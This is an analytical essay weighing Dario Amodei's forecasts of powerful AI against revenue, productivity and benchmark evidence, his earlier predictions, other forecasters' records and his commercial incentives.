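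The customer data fit Amodei's account but do not prove it. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much as they did then. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so roughly three-quarters of it may now come from firms that were already customers. Spending would grow this way if companies started with a small trial and then extended it to more departments. But Anthropic released much better models during the year, and customers may have spent more because they could hand over more work. Anthropic does not publish figures for spending on one unchanged model, which would separate the two explanations.

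AI revenue is also still tiny beside the $50 trillion wage bill that Patel cited. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $150 billion a year on Anthropic's accounting, or 0.3% of that amount. If AI did its work for a tenth of what people would charge, that revenue would pay for work worth 3% of the world's wages. Slow diffusion probably explains part of the shortfall. Another part must be that firms hire people for whole jobs, and AI can so far do many tasks but few whole jobs.

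### Output per hour

If AI were replacing human work on a large scale, output per hour would rise quickly. In American businesses outside farming, it rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the growth since the previous quarter as an annual rate. The rise over those three months was about 0.9%, and single quarters vary a lot.

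The yearly rise of 2.1% in output per hour gives a rough upper limit on how much work AI took over. If AI had replaced a tenth of all working hours with no loss of output, output per hour would have risen by 11%. A 2.1% rise corresponds to about 2% of hours, even if AI caused all of it. Some of the rise surely had other causes, because productivity also grew in most years before businesses used much AI.

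That ceiling is compatible with AI being very useful to the firms that buy it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $15.6 billion higher than a year before, or about $62 billion at an annual rate. That increase is about 0.2% of American output, which is somewhat over $30 trillion a year. If all the customers were American and each extra dollar they spent brought them three dollars of additional output, productivity would be about 0.6% higher, which is too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the statistics. The estimate would be higher if it included other AI companies and lower if it excluded customers abroad.

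The productivity figures therefore do not support the idea that AI can already do most jobs, but Amodei had not said that it could. When asked, he told Patel that he did not believe AI was "basically at AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities), and that a country of geniuses would be obvious if it existed. Patel's objection is a stronger argument against the view that human-level AI has already arrived and only slow adoption hides it.

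Amodei uses diffusion to explain why revenue might come late. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after powerful AI, and said he could "even stretch it to five years", though he doubted it would take that long. His example was medicine, where an AI might invent a cure quickly but patients would have to wait for it to be manufactured and approved. Disappointing revenue would therefore not refute his prediction.

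Rapid revenue growth would not confirm that powerful AI had arrived. Amodei expected that powerful AI might increase a company's sales threefold to fivefold a year, or perhaps tenfold, even once they reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's sales are smaller than that but are already growing at such a rate, with models that he would not call powerful AI. At the third quarter's pace, they would pass $1 trillion a year around the middle of 2028. To find out whether a country of geniuses had arrived by then, one would have to look at what the models could do without supervision.

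## Forecasts, surveys and how past predictions turned out

Amodei has made public forecasts about AI since at least 2023, and enough of their target dates have passed to judge how well he predicts the trend.

### Amodei's earlier forecasts

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought that in two or three years an hour's conversation with a model could be "basically like" talking to a generally well-educated person, unless companies or governments slowed development for safety reasons. He said models able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy might come later.

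That forecast looks broadly right. By January 2025 a model could score 75% on a doctoral-level science exam, and by the end of that year GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten experienced professionals in 71% of comparisons on self-contained office tasks. A determined questioner could probably still have told that such a model was an AI, but Amodei had not predicted otherwise. He had also said only that what he described "could" happen and had named no test, so the forecast was hard to prove wrong.

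Amodei's distinction between thresholds has also held up. He told Patel that a model better than the average person at everything might still do little for AI research, because to help there it would have to speed up the work of the thousand best experts. He also expected companies to take a long time to fit even a capable model into their work.

In the same interview he doubted "any kind of precise mathematical or exponential prediction" and called the trend a "metaphorical exponential". He admitted that he had once expected models to pass quickly through the whole range of human ability. Instead they had reached human level at different times in different skills, and he concluded that intelligence "isn't a spectrum". This view fits the evidence since then better than the single rising quantity he described in Delhi.

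Amodei's forecast about programming has caused more argument. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the transcript of an event on 10 March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

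In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. The original forecast had no such restriction. He also recalled making it eight or nine months earlier, but he had made it eleven months earlier. Counting from the date he recalled would move the deadline from September 2025 to November or December. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, which is compatible with 90% but doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached 90% by September 2025.

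Amodei complained to Patel that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. The transcript supports him, because in the same answer he had said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should work with other code and whether its design was secure. He described to Patel a series of steps in which AI first writes 90% of the lines of code and then all of them. Next it does 90% of today's engineering tasks from start to finish, and then all of those. Only after that does demand for engineers fall by 90%.

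Patel pointed out that the first step means little. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in a sense, and lines written are not the same as work saved. Amodei agreed. The 90% forecast may have been right at Anthropic, but it was too early for programming as a whole, and it concerned only the easiest step on Amodei's scale.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
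|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An hour's talk with a model could be like talking to an educated person | 2025–2026 | Broadly right, though without an agreed test |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | Too early overall, perhaps right at some companies |
| March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Too early |
| January 2026 | AI eliminates half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2027–2031 | Not yet due |

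Fortune (2026) reported the last of these, which Amodei made both at Davos and in his January essay. According to the article, the essay predicted AI "as capable as all humans" within two years, but Amodei had made that conditional on the exponential continuing.

Amodei has also made a forecast that the public can hardly check. In 2023 he told the US Senate that models were two to three years from potentially enabling large-scale biological attacks. He explained to Patel that he meant a substantial risk, perhaps 50-50, not a certainty. In March 2025 he said that Anthropic's models were approaching a similar level of danger and might reach it that year. Anthropic itself tests its models for this danger and decides whether they have reached that level.

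### How his date for powerful AI has moved

Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI, the higher of his two standards, have changed less in their dates than in their confidence.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | As early as 2026, but possibly much later | 2026 or after |
| Early 2025 | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 2026–2030 |
| March 2025 | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70–80% confidence | 2027–2029 |
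| February 2026 | About even odds of one to three years, and 90% within ten | 2027–2029, or by 2036 |
| June 2026 | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two | 2027–2028 |

In October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* offered 2026 as a guess at the earliest plausible date for powerful AI. Powerful AI has not arrived, and 2026 is nearly over, but a forecast of the earliest date can only be wrong if the event happens sooner.

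The forecasts of March 2025 and February 2026 are more informative, because both cover the period to early 2029. At the Council, Amodei was 70–80% confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates would arrive by then. Eleven months later he put it at about 50%. In early 2025 he had also been almost certain that it would arrive by 2030, but in February 2026 he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2036. All these figures were rough, so he may have been speaking loosely. But they do not show him growing more certain as the date approached, although he sounded that way in the Delhi speech.

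In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the exponential had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted that programming would take the lead. In September, CBS News wrote in the heading of a video of its interview with him that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. He had predicted in January that AI's help with research would speed up progress, so he seems to have foreseen the effect but misjudged its size or timing.

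An error of a year or two would be small in a forecast for 2050, but it is as long as the wait for something Amodei expects in one to three years.

### How other forecasters did

The most useful comparison is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

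Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
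| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's median estimate for revenue by the end of 2026 is $225 billion. This is the only one of his forecasts that he thinks might have been too optimistic.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, about 28 years before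 the survey's median date. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who expected rapid progress on unsolved problems. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons why he predicted slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, when he should have treated it like a rise from 10% to 20%. People who plot low scores as plain percentages will nearly always underestimate later gains.

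The record supports trend-based forecasting, but mostly for questions about benchmarks with checkable answers. AI has improved fastest on these benchmarks, and they make up much of Todd's scorecard. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was also closer to the forecast than the test scores were. The "most things" in Amodei's New Delhi claim include a great deal of work that is unlike the problems in FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench.

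Amodei fits Todd's description of company leaders fairly well. If his "three to six months" for 90% of code meant as much as 18 months, the deadline was September 2026, which is much easier to defend. Stretching his one to three years for powerful AI by up to the same factor of three gives a range from 2027 to 2035. The upper end is close to the ten-year horizon at which he puts his confidence at 90%. However, Todd's rule comes from short forecasts, and nobody knows whether long ones overrun in the same proportion.

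### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

Even professional trend forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her central estimate to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

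METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was no longer very plausible that after another ten months of progress AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. At the doubling time METR found in November, the horizon would pass her first estimate by late May and her 40-hour figure in August. It would reach 100 hours in early January, so her second guess was close to the trend.

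Cotra accepted that the trend was exponential, but her first forecast failed because she gave too much weight to the old doubling time. Anyone extending Amodei's line also has to choose a doubling time, because his range of four to twelve months includes both the old one and the newer one, as well as others.

She had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, including coming up with ideas, by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters told her this seemed high. After Opus 4.6, the estimate seemed about right to her again, and she wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out that outcome. With less than four weeks of the year left, it has not happened, which was the likelier result given a 10% chance.

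Extrapolation did better on the question of when AI would overtake the best human forecasters, which is much like Amodei's. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted 2026 or 2027. He believes AI has now overtaken the best forecasters, partly because founders of forecasting companies told him about their trading profits.

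Public contests suggest that AI now forecasts about as well as skilled humans, but not clearly better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The summer contest ended in a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals finished above every bot (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

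The extrapolators were therefore right to within about a year. But they had a single score for both people and machines, so they could extend the machines' trend until it reached the human level. Amodei has no such score, and nobody has established a human level for "most things".

### Comparing the finishing lines

Forecasters who give similar dates for human-level AI often mean different achievements.

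| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Delhi, February 2026 | Surpass most humans at most cognitive things | "A small number of years" |
| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | Outdo Nobel laureates in most fields and work alone for weeks | About 50% in one to three years |
| Hassabis, Davos, January 2026 | Show all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
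| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers | 50% by mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Be worth more to an AI company than the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. Its standards are unusually concrete because they rest on a choice a company might face. AI meets the first, Automated Coder, when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It meets the second, Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Only the third, AI that dominates top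 experts, is comparable to Amodei's "powerful AI".

All three standards are harder to meet than the Delhi standard in the fields they cover, but the first two cover only a narrow range of work. An AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be worse than most adults at calming an angry customer. An AI would fail Hassabis's standard, however, if it lacked even one ability, such as thinking up a new scientific theory.

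In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The three had shortened their estimate of how long time horizons take to double, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

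Less than three months later the group changed its forecast sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest reason. They calculated that the study implied AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then extended several trends, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does and its staff's estimates of their own productivity. Most of the resulting dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher fell between February 2027 and mid-2028.

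The update makes the group's forecast at least as early as Amodei's was in February, but it does not independently confirm his. Much of the evidence comes from inside his company, and METR's own estimate was very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want one.

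The group had felt more confident in August but moved its dates substantially after one report, which is a reason to doubt how precise such forecasts are. Its original scenario, *AI 2027*, has still been one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something that takes two years in the scenario would take from about two years and three months to almost three years.

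### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Sceptics make a better case for a longer wait when they accept that AI is useful and improving quickly, but question how much remains to be done. Understanding AI describes another camp that considers AI not just overhyped but practically useless, a view that is hard to maintain when thousands of firms each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year.

In February 2026, Patel argued that if AI were close to automating software engineering, there should have been a flood of new programs and features that would not otherwise exist. People reported starting many projects with Claude Code, but he could not see such a flood in the wider world. He also argued that even an AI that never needed help with code might contribute less than its makers expect, because jobs and the world are complicated. Amodei agreed that this was one reason the effects would not be instant,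 but he still expected them to be very fast.

The evidence since then only partly answers Patel. Engineers at Anthropic ship several times as much code as before, but output per hour across American businesses has grown at an ordinary rate. The extra code may take time to produce visible benefits, or much of it may be worth little.

Cotra expected a longer wait because research needs judgement and creativity, in which she thought AI was still behind human researchers. Even after she abandoned her first forecast, she considered full automation of AI research much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026. METR later found that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement, which supports her view. Hassabis suspects that an ingredient is missing, which would also imply a longer wait.

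However, some reasons of this kind no longer hold because AI has improved. In 2025 de Neufville doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at finding insights near the limits of human knowledge. A year later he withdrew that objection because models were solving important open problems in mathematics. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast also looks weaker now than when he made it. These cases should lower confidence in claims that AI lacks some general ability, but some of those claims may still be right, especially those about work whose results are hard to check.

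Another reason for doubt is that trends end. According to The Decoder, Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, quoted a saying among her colleagues that "the exponential continues until it doesn't". She said that each year people at the company had thought the pace could not last, and each year it had. She added that this did not guarantee it would continue, and that Anthropic could be wrong.

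### What Amodei stands to gain

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology whose future he predicts. Customers and investors who expect AI to overtake people soon have more reason to buy from it or invest in it. Anthropic filed in 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq. In September, ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) noted that a listing could value the company at many hundreds of billions of dollars, and that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings about AI as a way to build excitement.

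In 2025, the chairman of a Council on Foreign Relations event told Amodei that a cynic would describe Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing. Amodei replied that, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the company had delayed its first model by roughly six months because it was unsure about safety. He thought the delay had hurt the company commercially.

He has since asked for limits on his own products. In a November 2025 television interview, he said he wanted heavier regulation and fewer decisions left to the heads of AI companies (Rogelberg, 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). In June 2026 he told ABC News, in an interview published by Good Morning America, that the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "for too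 long the industry lied" about the risks.

These requests make it less likely that he is simply advertising, because a binding limit would cost Anthropic money. He still has a commercial interest, though. Warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful, and a slowdown that applies to everyone keeps the leading companies ahead. The requests also did not satisfy all of his staff. A few days before the September essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly.

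Commercial interest doesn't dictate a particular forecast, either. Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, all profit from demand for AI, but Fortune (2025) contrasted Amodei's gloomy prediction about white-collar jobs with the other two men's optimism. Amodei is also more cautious in his spending than in his speeches. Ma reported that he limits Anthropic's purchases of computing power in case his date is wrong by a year, which suggests he isn't certain of it.

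Amodei's commercial interest does not weaken the evidence that others collected, such as METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index. However, in his clearest miss, he predicted that AI would write a large share of code sooner than it did. An error in that direction fits his interest, because a coding tool is among Anthropic's most important products. One case proves little, but it is a reason to discount his short-term forecasts about programming.

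Amodei's interest matters most where outsiders cannot check his claims. In February he cited what he saw inside Anthropic, including how much its models helped its engineers. METR later examined some of this evidence and found a larger speed-up than he had claimed, which counts in his favour. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.
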